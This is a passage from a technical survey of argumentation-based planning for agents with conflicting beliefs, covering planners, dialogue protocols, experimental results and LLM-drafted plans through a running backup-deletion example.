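Suppose for now that the error report outweighs the log entry, nobody can show that the error concerned another tape, and the agents have a blank tape. The ordinary planner first returns a plan to delete backups 1 and 2. This plan fails the test because Copy(1) is not warranted. When starting facts conflict, the revision keeps the one with the higher preference, so it drops Copy(1) and keeps ¬Copy(1). The planner then returns a second plan, which passes: copy backup 1 to the blank tape, then delete backups 1 and 2. Without the blank tape, the second call would correctly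 return nothing. In both cases the agents argue only about beliefs that a candidate plan has used.

Conflicting descriptions of actions are harder to revise. In an example from Belesiotis, one agent believes that an action lights a lamp if the lamp has power, and another believes that it does so if the day was sunny. The agents predict different outcomes only when exactly one of these conditions holds. But if the disagreement ruins a plan, the revision planner removes the effect on that lamp from the action. It then misses any plan that uses the lamp when both conditions hold, although both agents would expect that plan to work. To keep such plans, the planner would have to store the history of actions as part of every state, which would make the number of states grow enormously. The method is therefore incomplete, meaning that it can miss an acceptable plan, but it is still sound, because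 every plan it returns has passed the test.

Belesiotis's other planner uses greedy hill-climbing, a kind of search that keeps moving to a better nearby state without looking back. It works as follows:

1. It finds out which of the starting facts are warranted and gives the ordinary planner only those.
2. It follows the resulting plan for as long as the next action is warranted. If the goal is then warranted, it stops.
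3. Otherwise it tries the actions that are warranted in the current state, in random order. After each one, it asks the ordinary planner for a new plan from the state that would follow.
4. It scores that state by how many actions at the start of the new plan are warranted in sequence. It moves to the first state that scores above zero and carries on from there.
5. It gives up if no neighbouring state scores above zero, or if it reaches a preset limit.

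In the backup example, this planner never passes along the claim that backup 1 has a copy, so the first plan it gets back already includes the blank tape. It has to evaluate the evidence for every fact in each state it reaches, relevant or not, though it can reuse its results from earlier states.

Hill-climbing is also incomplete, because a greedy move may lead to a dead end. Keeping a list of visited states, the usual way to avoid loops, does not work well here. Two states can contain the same statements with different evidence behind them, so a plan that fails from one may succeed from the other.

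### How often these planners succeed

No standard test problems existed for agents with conflicting beliefs, so Belesiotis adapted three domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In Rovers, vehicles explore a planet; in DriverLog, drivers and trucks deliver packages; and in Zeno-Travel, aircraft carry passengers. Each domain supplied five problems.

A program randomly added contradictions at rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and gave the beliefs random preference scores. It made 50 versions of each problem at each rate, so the full design has 3 × 5 × 6 × 50 = 4,500 instances per planner. The ordinary planner was Fast Forward, a well-known program from 2001. The baseline called it only once and tested the plan it returned.

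Every method solved every problem that contained no contradictions. The next table shows the success rates when only the starting facts conflicted. The revision and hill-climbing planners had identical rates, and the baseline's rates are in brackets.

| Contradiction rate | Rovers | DriverLog | Zeno-Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.6% (10.4%) | 55.2% (40.8%) | 73.2% (54.0%) |
| 0.2 | 9.6% (1.2%) | 28.0% (13.2%) | 47.2% (30.0%) |
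| 0.3 | 0.8% (0%) | 14.4% (4.8%) | 36.8% (13.2%) |
| 0.4 | 0.4% (0%) | 5.6% (1.6%) | 23.6% (7.6%) |
| 0.5 | 0% (0%) | 1.2% (0%) | 16.0% (4.0%) |

Using the arguments to correct the problem clearly helps, but success falls steeply as contradictions become more common. Belesiotis suggests that the domains differ because some offer more ways to reach the goal, or plans that depend on fewer conditions. A plan that depends on many conditions is more likely to include one that an agent disputes.

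When the agents' descriptions of actions conflicted as well, hill-climbing did better than revision.

| Contradiction rate | Planner | Rovers | DriverLog | Zeno-Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hill-climbing | 35.6% | 54.0% | 72.8% |
| | Revision | 33.6% | 47.2% | 63.2% |
| | Baseline | 8.4% | 30.4% | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | Hill-climbing | 5.2% | 24.0% | 40.4% |
| | Revision | 3.2% | 7.2% | 20.8% |
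| | Baseline | 0% | 1.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | Hill-climbing | 0.4% | 10.4% | 28.8% |
| | Revision | 0% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| | Baseline | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |

Hill-climbing's extra successes came at slower speeds. On Zeno-Travel at the highest rate, it averaged 8.5 seconds and 40 calls to the ordinary planner on the problems it solved, compared with a quarter of a second and about two calls for revision. Oddly, hill-climbing solved more of these problems when the action descriptions also conflicted (28.8%) than when only the starting facts did (16.0%). This may be because a second description of an action gives the team another way to use it.

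Belesiotis could not determine how many of the instances had an acceptable plan, because in the worst case a program would have to search every state. The tables still allow a comparison between planners, but a low figure may only mean that most of the problems had no acceptable plan. The Rovers results give some indirect evidence of this. When only the starting facts conflicted, revision and hill-climbing solved exactly the same instances by different routes, which would be surprising if many other instances had acceptable plans. When the actions conflicted too, hill-climbing found plans that the revision planner missed.

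Random contradictions also only roughly approximate real disagreements, which tend to come in clusters. A broken tape drive, for example, would cast doubt on every tape it had checked and on nothing else.

### Arguing while building the plan

Agents can also settle objections before a plan is complete. Most systems that do this build on partial-order planning, which, like Pollock's planner, works backwards from the goal. The planner keeps a list of open goals, which are statements the plan still has to make true, and fixes the order of two actions only when it needs to. A causal link records that one action supplies a fact that another relies on. A threat is anything that could make that fact false between the two actions, and the planner usually removes the threat by moving the action that causes it earlier or later.

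García, García and Simari introduced DeLP-POP in 2008 for a single planner. It combines this method with the defeasible rules of DeLP. Pardo and colleagues describe it and extend it to teams. In DeLP-POP, an argument can achieve an open goal just as an action can. For example, to delete backup 1, the planner needs Copy(1) to be true. No action in A's plan makes it true, but the log entry supports an argument for it, so the planner adds that argument to the plan as a step.

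Agents choose whether to perform an action, but an argument applies whenever its premises hold, even if no agent wants it to. A plan can therefore face new kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An action undoes what another action needs | An agent has loaded a tape to read it, and another step would eject it. | Eject the tape after reading it. |
| An action removes a premise of an argument | The argument that backup 1 has a copy rests on the log, and another step would clear the log. | Clear the log after deleting the backup. |
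| An argument defeats another argument | This morning's error report is a reason to think that the copy is unreadable. | Answer the objection, add an action that removes a fact it rests on, or act before that fact holds. |

The error report already exists, so A can't act before it. A could answer the objection by showing that the error concerned another tape, or add a step that replaces the faulty tape.

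In the team version, agents take turns suggesting additions to a partial plan and pointing out threats. They keep all the unfinished plans and always return to the one with the lowest cost. This is a form of A*, a standard search algorithm that adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. Pardo and colleagues use the simplest such estimate, zero. They prove that the agents will find a plan exactly when a central planner with all their knowledge would, and that no other plan will have a lower cost.

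In one example, Joe and Ann want the fastest way from Beijing to Taipei. Joe proposes flying, which takes two units of time, while the train and the ship together take nine. Ann objects that flying is dangerous because of volcanic ash reported in the news, and Joe replies that engine tests show no sign of ash. If Joe's reply had failed, the team could have gone back to an unfinished plan that used the train.

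Pajares Ferrando and Onaindia's system, DeLP-MAPOP, repeats three stages for each open goal. Their main example is getting an ambulance to a patient.

- **Proposal.** Each agent suggests ways to achieve the goal. An agent that knows of three hospitals with two ambulances each produces at least six proposals. Another may know from a tracking device that an ambulance is already at the patient's home, in which case an argument achieves the goal and nobody needs to act.
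- **Evaluation.** The agents argue about each proposal. One objects that traffic is heavy and the hospital is far away, so the ambulance will be late. A third agent replies that there is an express lane.
- **Selection.** The agents set aside proposals that lost the argument and those that look too expensive to complete. From the rest they choose the one that best fits their preferences. They keep the defeated proposals in case new information rescues them.

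The second agent can object to the journey because actions in this system do not achieve goals directly. Sending the ambulance establishes only that it has made the move. The agents then use a defeasible rule to infer that it is at the patient's home, and any agent with a reason to doubt that result can attack the rule.

Pajares Ferrando and Onaindia tested the system on health-care problems with teams of one to five agents, repeating each test 20 times. Even the largest problems, with 24 possible actions and 150 rules, were far smaller than the competition problems. None of the system's plans contained an action that the agents expected to fail, whereas up to 50% of the plans made without argumentation did. The plans made with argumentation also had no more actions than the others, but the agents always took longer to find them.

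The figure of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the agents judged which actions would fail using the same knowledge they had already used to filter the plans. The 50% is more informative, because it suggests that a team that plans without discussion may often rely on a step that one of its members has good reason to doubt. A later study, *Defeasible-argumentation-based multi-agent planning* (Pajares Ferrando and Onaindia De La Rivaherrera, 2017), tested a planner of this kind on two tasks from the planning competition. Its plans had lower costs and were more robust than those from a planner without argumentation and from another system that combined planning and argumentation.

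### Adding time

Some plans depend on the timing of actions as well as their order. In *A temporal argumentation approach to cooperative planning using dialogues*, Pardo and Godo give the example of two agents who must lift a table with a vase on it. They have to raise both sides together, because raising only one would tilt the table and the vase would fall and break.

Their system, t-DeLP, attaches a time to every statement, so ⟨broken, 10⟩ means that the vase is broken at time 10. The argument that the vase will survive assumes that an unbroken vase stays unbroken. Lifting the north side of the table supports the objection that the table tilts and the vase falls. Lifting the south side at the same moment supports the reply that a table with both sides raised is level. If the south side goes up even one moment later, the reply comes too late and the plan fails. A classical planner would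 need a separate action for lifting both sides, or extra conditions on each lift, but in t-DeLP the combined effect follows from the rules.

Pardo and Godo prove that agents who build a plan by taking turns in this system will find one whenever a central planner with all their information could, and that any plan they find is a real solution. If there is no solution, they eventually stop and report failure. They always finish because every goal has a deadline, which leaves a finite number of possible steps and objections. The proof does not show that they finish quickly, and Pardo and Godo leave efficiency to later work. The agents use breadth-first search, which explores all the shorter partial plans before any longer one, and only one agent speaks at a time.

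### What each method assumes

| Method | Can starting facts conflict? | When do agents argue? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision (Belesiotis) | Yes | After each complete plan | Any plan returned is acceptable, but the search can miss one |
| Hill-climbing (Belesiotis) | Yes | At each state the search reaches | The same |
| Team DeLP-POP (Pardo and colleagues) | No | As they add each step | The agents find a cheapest plan if any plan exists |
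| t-DeLP (Pardo and Godo) | No | As they add each step | The agents find a plan if any exists |

DeLP-MAPOP also requires the agents' starting facts to be consistent when combined. A and B can still meet this requirement by entering the log entry and the error report as facts, since neither agent disputes that these exist, and treating their conclusions about the tape as defeasible. The requirement becomes an obstacle if A reports that the log has an entry for backup 1 and B reports that it doesn't. Belesiotis's planners would instead treat those reports as two more pieces of evidence to weigh.

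The methods also differ in how they decide which argument is stronger. Belesiotis uses preference scores, while Pardo and colleagues use specificity. In t-DeLP, an argument is stronger if it uses more facts and weaker if it assumes that things have stayed the same. A designer could instead rank kinds of information in a fixed order, such as observations first, then records, then assumptions. That would be simple to apply, but this morning's error report would then always outrank the log, even if the scanner often named the wrong tape.

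### Plans drafted by language models

A developer building such a team today would probably have a language model do much of the drafting. The model can write the plan itself, or it can write a formal description of the problem, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for a classical planner to solve. Either way, a program can check the resulting plan action by action against a formal model of the task.

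In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on plans that models wrote themselves. They described 50 tasks in ordinary English and kept a PDDL version of each hidden from the models. The validator VAL checked whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. When models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When models acted one step at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold. The models could check the current state before acting, but did so for only 7.3% of their actions.

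Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 8.9% of attempts. This would be a serious weakness for A and B, because no permitted plan frees 300 GB in three of the four cases in the backup example. A program that nearly always produces a plan might well delete a backup anyway.

These percentages are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are old and were not trained for long reasoning. Their design advice does not depend on the exact numbers. They recommend using a sound validator to stop impossible actions before an agent performs them, so that safety doesn't depend on whether the model checks them.

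When a language model writes the formal description, errors can enter before the planner starts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of language models on tasks where some facts were hidden, such as which rooms were connected, using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Some versions of the system planned only from what they had observed, while others guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. Both solved a similar share of the tasks, but the versions that guessed had many more failed attempts in most settings. When given statistics about the usual layout, the versions that guessed needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious versions.

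The models treated those statistics almost as certainties. A model told that one room lay west of another 83% of the time could write the connection into the PDDL file as a fact. In the backup example, a model could likewise turn the log entry into the fact that backup 1 has a copy. The classical planner would then find A's plan, and the validator would pass it, because the file they both used would leave out B's objection.

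A formal check shows only that a plan works if the formal model is right. When agents disagree, they can check the plan against a separate model for each agent. A's plan passes under A's model, but under B's, VAL would report that it fails at the deletion of backup 1 because the precondition Copy(1) does not hold. This identifies the belief that A and B need to argue about, and they can then revise the problem and ask for another plan, as in Belesiotis's loop. If a plan passes under every agent's model, the agents only have to settle whether the goal in the files is the one Dana meant.

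## Running the discussion between the agents

So far, one program has usually had access to all the agents' arguments when testing a plan. In the tape dispute, though, A has the backup log and B has this morning's error report, and neither knows what else the other has. They need a protocol, a set of rules for who may speak, what counts as a reply and when the discussion ends.

### Exchanging arguments instead of beliefs

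Belesiotis and colleagues have the agents start from a concrete plan and resolve only the conflicts that affect whether it will work. Merging all the agents' beliefs would waste effort on disagreements that no plan depends on.

An argument is also more useful to the other agent than a bare belief. If B sends only ¬Copy(1), A learns that B disagrees but has nothing to check. If B sends the error report and the rule that connects it to the tape, A can look up the report and may find a mistake in it. B can keep its records about other tapes private because the objection doesn't rely on them.

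### A dispute about the tape, move by move

Belesiotis and colleagues based their protocol on iterated disputes, a kind of two-player game that Dunne and Bench-Capon analysed in 2003. One agent proposes and defends a plan, and the other challenges it.

| Move | Who makes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Proposer | Puts forward a plan |
| Counter | Either agent | Attacks the argument the other agent has just played |
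| Backup | Challenger | Returns to an earlier argument and attacks it in a new way |
| Retract | Proposer | Withdraws a failed defence and starts a new one |
| Accept | Challenger | Agrees to the plan |
| Close | Either agent | Ends the discussion |

The two agents recover from a failed argument differently because their tasks differ. The challenger needs only one objection that works, so if one fails, it can go back and try another. The proposer needs a set of answers that deals with every objection at once, so if one answer fails, it has to withdraw that answer and build a different defence.

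Suppose A and B still both take "old" to mean more than 30 days old, and B now has a reply to the claim that the error concerned another tape. The dispute could go as follows.

| Turn | Agent | Move | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Propose | Delete backups 1 and 2. The log records a tape copy of backup 1. |
| 2 | B | Counter | This morning's scan reported an error, so the copy is unreadable. |
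| 3 | A | Counter | The error concerned another tape. |
| 4 | B | Counter | The serial number in the error report matches the one in the log. |
| 5 | A | Retract | A withdraws its claim about another tape. |
| 6 | B | Counter | This morning's scan reported an error, so the copy is unreadable. |
| 7 | A | Counter | An operator cleaned the drive at noon, and a second scan read the whole tape. |
| 8 | B | Backup | The log entry lists only 120 GB of the 200 GB in backup 1. |
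| 9 | A | Counter | A later entry lists the other 80 GB on the same tape. |
| 10 | B | Accept | B agrees to the plan. |
| 11 | A | Close | The discussion ends. |

B has learned about the second scan and the later log entry, and no longer has reason to think backup 1 lacks a complete copy. A has learned that the error report did concern the right tape. Its plan survived, but one of its original reasons for trusting the tape was wrong. Without the second scan, A would have had no answer at turn 7 and would have needed another plan, such as copying backup 1 to a blank tape first.

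Neither agent has learned anything about the other's beliefs on unrelated matters.

### Why the dispute ends and when its result is sound

The dispute must end if each agent has a finite number of arguments. B cannot repeat a failed attack within the same line of argument, and A cannot return to a defence it has retracted, so one of them eventually runs out of moves. This could still take a long time if there are many arguments to combine.

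The result is sound, meaning that it agrees with what the agents would conclude from all their arguments together, if two conditions hold. The first is that neither agent starts with two arguments that attack each other. Every attack then runs between A's arguments and B's, so A's defence cannot contradict itself. The second is that B plays every relevant argument it has. When B runs out of moves, A's defence then answers every attack that either agent could build. The defence is therefore admissible in Dung's sense, and the argument for the plan belongs to at least one preferred extension.

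That is only the credulous standard, so A's argument from the log could survive a tie with the error report by attacking the report in return. A designer who wants the grounded standard can forbid the proposer from repeating an argument within one line of discussion. A would then need independent evidence, such as the second scan.

Suppose A also has a note that the second scan read the wrong tape. The note undermines A's argument at turn 7, but B can't use it because B has never seen it, and A wouldn't raise it because A's role is to attack B's arguments. The agents would then accept a plan that their combined beliefs do not support. A should therefore look for conflicts among its own beliefs before the discussion begins.

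The result can also be wrong if B knows that somebody has overwritten part of the tape but doesn't mention it, to save time or because the record is confidential. The discussion may never end if an agent can always invent another argument, as a language model can. A limit on the number of turns would stop it, but the agents might not have answered every objection.

### Fuller disclosure and larger groups

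In an inquiry dialogue, the agents work together to find out what their evidence supports, without one defending a claim and the other challenging it. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* describes an earlier system of this kind, in which the agents put forward every argument that may be relevant and then apply one shared ranking of values. Their combined knowledge determines the result, so it doesn't matter who speaks first or which argument an agent chooses.

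An inquiry would give the agents less privacy than the dispute above, in which B revealed only what it needed for its objections. In an inquiry, B would also have to reveal relevant arguments that turned out to change nothing, such as the tape drive's history of failures. The agents would also have to agree on the shared ranking.

Adding agents brings in more evidence. For instance, a tape operator's agent might know why the first scan failed. But if every message goes to the whole group, information that B is willing to share with A also reaches the operator.

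*A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Kok, Meyer and colleagues) extends a two-party protocol to any number of agents. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and each proposal has its own tree of replies. An agent ends its turn by skipping, and the discussion ends when the number of consecutive skips is one more than the number of agents. An objection counts as abandoned only when every agent has given it up.

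Kok and colleagues describe a rule that keeps the discussion focused by requiring every attack to be relevant. Under the strict version, an attack must change whether a proposal stands. A weaker version lets agents supply spare reasons in advance, which takes more messages and reveals more information. In their example, three agents are choosing a restaurant. One recommends a bistro for its steaks, and another adds that the seafood is great. When the third objects that the bistro no longer serves steaks, the seafood still supports the proposal. Under the strict rule, the second agent would have had to save its point about seafood until the argument about steaks had failed.

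In Kok and colleagues' framework, a question counts as an attack. If B asks A to justify its plan, the plan is not accepted until A supplies an argument. This puts the burden of proof on the proposer, which makes sense when a mistake would be permanent. But Kok and colleagues acknowledge that an aggressive agent could question everything, and no agent has to concede. In Belesiotis's test, by contrast, a question without evidence has no effect.

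### Agents with aims of their own

The tape dispute is an example of persuasion, in which agents disagree about a claim and try to change each other's minds. Deliberation begins when agents need to act. They share a goal, but there may be several ways to reach it, and each agent also has its own interests, so they may still disagree about what to do after answering every factual objection.

Kok and colleagues sort the proposals into three groups. A proposal is justifiable if it has survived the objections to it, defensible if an objection to it still stands, and invalid if its proposer has withdrawn it. Agents can also say which proposals they prefer. Kok and colleagues leave the final choice to the system's designer, who might use a vote, an authority or a formula that combines the preferences. A defensible proposal may even win if the agents strongly prefer it.

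For example, A might propose deleting backups 1 and 2 immediately, while B proposes copying backup 1 to a blank tape first. Both plans could be justifiable after the second scan. The choice would then depend on whether the extra copy is worth the time it takes to make, and more evidence about the first tape might not settle that.

Black and Atkinson let agents agree on an action without agreeing on why. Each argument is a claim that an action promotes or demotes some value, and each agent ranks the values in its own way. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it is acceptable under that agent's ranking. Black and Atkinson assume that the agents do not disagree about the facts, so the agents would need to settle factual disputes separately.

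In the main example, two agents are choosing between a Chinese and an Italian restaurant. The first cares most about distance and the second about cost. The second proposes the Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first proposes the Italian one and happens to argue that it is cheap too. The second agrees because of the cost, and the first is happy because the restaurant is close. They reach a decision without pooling their knowledge or revealing their full rankings.

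Each agent follows a simple strategy:

1. It agrees to an action the other has proposed, if it finds that action agreeable.
2. Otherwise, it gives an argument for an action that it does find agreeable.
3. If it has no such argument left, it argues against a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
4. If it has nothing to add, it moves to close the discussion.

Black and Atkinson prove that these discussions always end, and that if some action is agreeable to both agents at the end, they will have agreed on one. But the agents can miss an agreement that their combined arguments would support. Black and Atkinson's example has four values, v1 to v4, and one possible action.

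| | Values, most important first | Arguments for the action | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | v3, v1, v4, v2 | It promotes v2 | It demotes v1 |
| Agent 2 | v2, v1, v4, v3 | It promotes v3; it promotes v4 | None |

Agent 2 has two reasons for the action and arbitrarily picks the one about v4. Agent 1 cares more about v1 than v4, so it objects that the action demotes v1. Agent 2 also cares more about v1 than about the values behind either of its reasons, so it stops supporting the action, and both agents close the discussion.

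Each agent had an argument that would have convinced the other. Agent 1 cares most about v3, which Agent 2 never mentioned. Agent 2 cares most about v2, which Agent 1 did not mention because the strategy lets an agent argue only for actions it already finds agreeable. Black and Atkinson suggest that agents could use their partners' earlier replies to learn what those partners value, and choose their arguments accordingly. The agents would also have found the two missing arguments through an inquiry, but they would have had to reveal more.

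### Does exchanging arguments help?

Toniolo, Norman and Sycara (2011) designed a deliberation protocol for partners with different objectives and norms (rules that oblige or forbid an action). They tested an updated version in *An Empirical Study of Argumentation Schemes for Deliberative Dialogue* (2012), using a simulated evacuation after a disaster. One agent acted for the local authority and the other for a humanitarian organisation. Each already had its own plan, with an average of 50 actions and five objectives.

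An agent could object that a proposed action clashed with something it was doing at the same time, interfered with a later step, broke a norm or ruled out one of its goals. For example, the authority proposes to cut off the water in one area. The organisation objects that it needs the water to build and run a field hospital there. The authority replies that the water is contaminated and that it has a duty to cut off the supply. Now that the organisation knows the reason and the timing, it can move the hospital instead of abandoning it.

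Toniolo and colleagues selected 275 pairs of plans with between 25 and 75 conflicts and ran each pair under three protocols. In the control protocol, the agents could only accept or reject proposed actions. In the asymmetric protocol, one agent attacked proposals and the other defended them. In the symmetric protocol, both agents could attack and defend. The agents revised their plans after each discussion.

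The three protocols removed a similar number of conflicts (p = 0.112), but agents in the control group often did so by giving up goals. When Toniolo and colleagues counted only the conflicts that agents solved without giving up a goal, both argument protocols did significantly better than the control, which solved roughly the same number however many conflicts there were. The symmetric protocol did best, though its discussions were longer because the agents also explained their own commitments.

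These results show that explaining a conflict helps agents find a way around it, but not that the explanation has to be an argument. The agents in the control group had to pick new times at random, while the others used the times they had learned from the discussion. Agents that exchanged timetables without arguing might have done just as well, although they would have revealed more of their plans.

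### Choosing what to ask

An agent with a long list of possible objections also has to decide which to raise first. Medellin-Gasque and colleagues studied this choice in *Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans*, using 28 of the 65 critical questions on a revised version of their list. Two agents, John and Paul, had to agree on how to travel together from Inverness to Paris. Combining four sets of beliefs and plans with five sets of preferences gave 20 test cases. Each agent started the discussion once under each method of choosing questions.

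Both strategies began by comparing the proposal with the listener's own beliefs and keeping only the questions about points where the two differed. The first strategy then asked whether the plan was suitable before asking whether its details were valid, while the second started with the details. A third method skipped the comparison and asked questions at random. The numbers of questions below are averages of the reported counts over the ten runs in each group.

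| Situation | Suitability first | Details first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in beliefs or plans | 1.4 | 1.4 | 139.2 |
| John's main plans are invalid, and Paul has false beliefs | 13.7 | 9.2 | 159.4 |
| Each agent has some invalid plans | 7.5 | 5.9 | 119.0 |
| John has false beliefs and an invalid plan | 11.3 | 13.7 | 151.5 |

The two orders gave similar numbers, so most of the saving must come from the comparison. A and B could do the same by asking only about plan steps that contradict their own beliefs, but then neither will ask about a mistake they share.

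The order of the questions rarely affected which plan the agents chose, but who spoke first affected it in about half of the test cases. In the second situation in the table, the agents always agreed if John started and never did if Paul started. The agent that started could keep proposing plans until the other accepted one, while the other could propose only its favourite, so when Paul started, John never got to propose the one valid plan. The study suggests repeating the discussion with the other agent going first, with a procedure for choosing between the results if they differ. A simpler remedy would be to allow both agents the same number of proposals.

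### Turning language models' discussions into argument graphs

Language models can hold a discussion in ordinary English, but this makes it harder to tell which objections they have answered. In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate requirements for software systems, then turned the discussions into formal argument graphs. Five agents each represented one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and compliance. A sixth agent coordinated them.

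The agents proposed requirements and criticised one another's proposals in pairs, for up to three rounds. A language model then read the record and picked out the proposals, critiques and refinements, which are revised proposals that respond to a critique. A program added attacks by three rules:

- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces.
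- A refinement attacks the critique it resolves.

Finally, the program computed which arguments to accept, using either the grounded extension or a preferred one. It kept the accepted proposals and refinements as requirements, along with a record of the arguments behind them.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on five projects, including a self-driving car and a cash machine, in 30 runs with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They compared it with a version that used the same agents but merged their proposals by fixed priorities. Three raters scored how well each system justified 21 requirements both had produced. The average score was 4.32 out of 5 with the argument graph and 3.07 without it.

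The higher score may show only that some explanation is better than none, because the raters saw the graph and a record of its arguments for one system but only the final list of requirements for the other. Comparing the graph with a good written summary of the same discussion would be more useful. The raters also did not agree closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On average, the system could trace only 40.9% of the accepted requirements all the way back through the discussion.

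The argument graph may also have left out useful requirements. A language model scored the accepted requirements as covering 84.7% of the relevant clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98.2% for the version without the graph, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). According to Cheng and colleagues, most of the gap arose because a later refinement replaced an earlier one without repeating everything in it. A and B would have the same problem if they agreed to verify the tape before deleting backup 1, but A left out that step when rewriting the plan.

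When the agents negotiated only in pairs, the graphs had no cycles, so the grounded and preferred extensions were identical. Cheng and colleagues then added a round in which agents from different pairs criticised each other's proposals. This produced mutual attacks, and the two kinds of extension began to differ.

| | Pairs only | With the extra round |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that are part of a cycle | 0% | 25% |
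| Accepted arguments, grounded | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Accepted arguments, preferred | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Clauses covered, grounded | 84.7% | 78.3% |
| Clauses covered, preferred | 84.7% | 86.2% |

For the self-driving car, a fast method of combining sensor data conflicted with a limit on power use. The grounded extension left out both requirements, and the system flagged the gap for a person to review. The system's preferred extension kept the fast method because the project ranked efficiency above energy use.

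All five agents began with the same project description, so these experiments do not test whether language models share information that only one of them has. A and B would most need to share such information, because the plan can depend on a scan that only one of them knows about.

### Attacks that nobody made

The system can also use a language model to look for conflicts that the agents did not raise. It adds an attack if the model's confidence is above a set threshold. It added none at the main threshold of 0.85, but at 0.50 it added 18 for the self-driving car and 9 for a bookkeeping system. Some of these may have been real conflicts that the agents missed, but Dung's framework treats a mistaken attack the same as a sound one. If the model wrongly labels two requirements as conflicting and the system adds an attack in each direction, the grounded extension can exclude both.

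A single attack can change the result, as in the main example from Cheng and colleagues. The safety agent wants to allow 500 milliseconds to combine and check the car's sensor data, but the efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30. The safety agent then suggests a fast check for most cases and a slower one for unusual cases. It refines this proposal after another objection, and the efficiency agent accepts.

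The grounded extension contains the final design, as expected, and also the original proposal of 500 milliseconds. The original proposal is included because every argument attacking it is defeated. The final design defeats the first refinement, which had replaced the original proposal, and the efficiency agent's acceptance defeats that agent's earlier objection that 500 milliseconds was too slow. Cheng and colleagues explain that the original proposal records the safety agent's initial aim, and that a later stage merges it with the final design.

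The attack from the acceptance to the earlier objection comes from the language model's judgement that the two conflict, not from any of the three rules. Without it, the objection would survive and the original proposal would stay out. The rules also contribute to the original's return because they treat replacing a proposal as attacking it, and a replacement that is itself replaced can no longer keep the original out. A simpler approach would be to mark superseded proposals as withdrawn before computing which arguments to accept.

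### Agreement without a reason

Treating an agent's consent as an argument creates a broader problem, because the consent then replaces the evidence that should have justified it. If B says "go ahead" and the system counts this as defeating the scan error, the graph looks the same whether B learned about the second scan or simply gave in. Language models may give in because their partner sounds confident or because the conversation has gone on for long.

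A limit on the number of rounds can hide the same problem. Cheng and colleagues let a negotiation end early if the requirement had almost stopped changing, but it usually ran to the three-round limit. A discussion that stops at a limit may still contain objections that nobody has answered, so the system should report those objections separately from the agreed points.

The protocol can also require an agent to give a reason when it accepts a plan. Under Black and Atkinson's strategy, an agent agrees to an action only if it has an acceptable argument for that action. The protocol could similarly require B to name the argument that answered each of its objections. At turn 10 of the tape dispute, B would cite the second scan and the later log entry. If B could not cite anything, its objection would remain open, and the agents would know that they still disagreed about the tape.

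## Agreeing on a plan when no argument settles the facts

Suppose A and B have shown each other everything they know about the tape, and neither can answer the other's last objection. A thinks there is a 0.99 probability that the tape copy is good, and B thinks it is 0.4. Both still read "old" as more than 30 days, so they agree to delete backup 2 and disagree only about backup 1. If they keep backup 1 because they can't agree, the disk will be 150 GB short on Friday.

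They have five main options.

| Option | For the backups | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Try to restore backup 1 from the tape | It may end the dispute | It takes time, and some facts can't be tested |
| Make the plan conditional | Agree now what to do if the restore works and if it fails | The agents need not argue again after the result | Somebody has to plan every branch |
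| Choose a plan that works under every belief | Move backup 1 to rented storage | No agent has to give way | It may cost more, or there may be no such plan |
| Weigh the beliefs | Combine 0.99 and 0.4 into one probability | It takes account of how sure each agent is | The agents have to agree on the weights |
| Let an agreed authority decide | Ask the agent that runs the tape drives | It is quick, and responsibility is clear | The authority may be wrong |

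### Testing before acting

Suppose that wrongly deleting the only copy costs 200, moving the backup to rented storage costs 5, and a restore test costs 1. If the test succeeds, the agents delete backup 1, and if it fails, they move it. An agent that gives probability p to a good copy expects these losses:

- **Delete now:** 200(1 − p)
- **Move:** 5
- **Test, then act:** 1 + 5(1 − p)

| Plan | A (p = 0.99) | B (p = 0.4) |
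|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 2 | 120 |
| Move | 5 | 5 |
| Test, then act | 1.05 | 4 |

Both agents rank the test first, although A expects it to succeed and B expects it to fail. Testing beats moving when p is above 0.2 and beats deleting when p is below about 0.995, so the agents don't have to agree on p as long as both their values lie in that range. If A's probability were 0.999, A would expect to lose only 0.2 by deleting at once and would think the test wasn't worth running.

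The calculation assumes the test is never wrong. Suppose a bad copy passes with probability f, so that the agents delete a backup they needed. The expected loss from testing becomes 1 + (1 − p)(5 + 195f). If f is 0.05, the loss is about 1.15 for A, which still prefers the test, and 9.85 for B, which would rather move the backup. B prefers moving the backup whenever f exceeds about 0.009. A test can therefore settle a dispute only if the agents broadly agree on its reliability.

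The agents also need some authority for using a cost of 200, because it assumes the company would risk losing the only copy if the expected benefit were large enough. If Dana wants them to treat the company's rule against this as absolute, even A must rule out deleting without a test.

"Test, then act" is a conditional plan, which planning researchers also call a contingent plan. Committing to both branches before the test is useful because A might otherwise respond to a failed test by arguing that the test was faulty.

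### Plans that work under every belief

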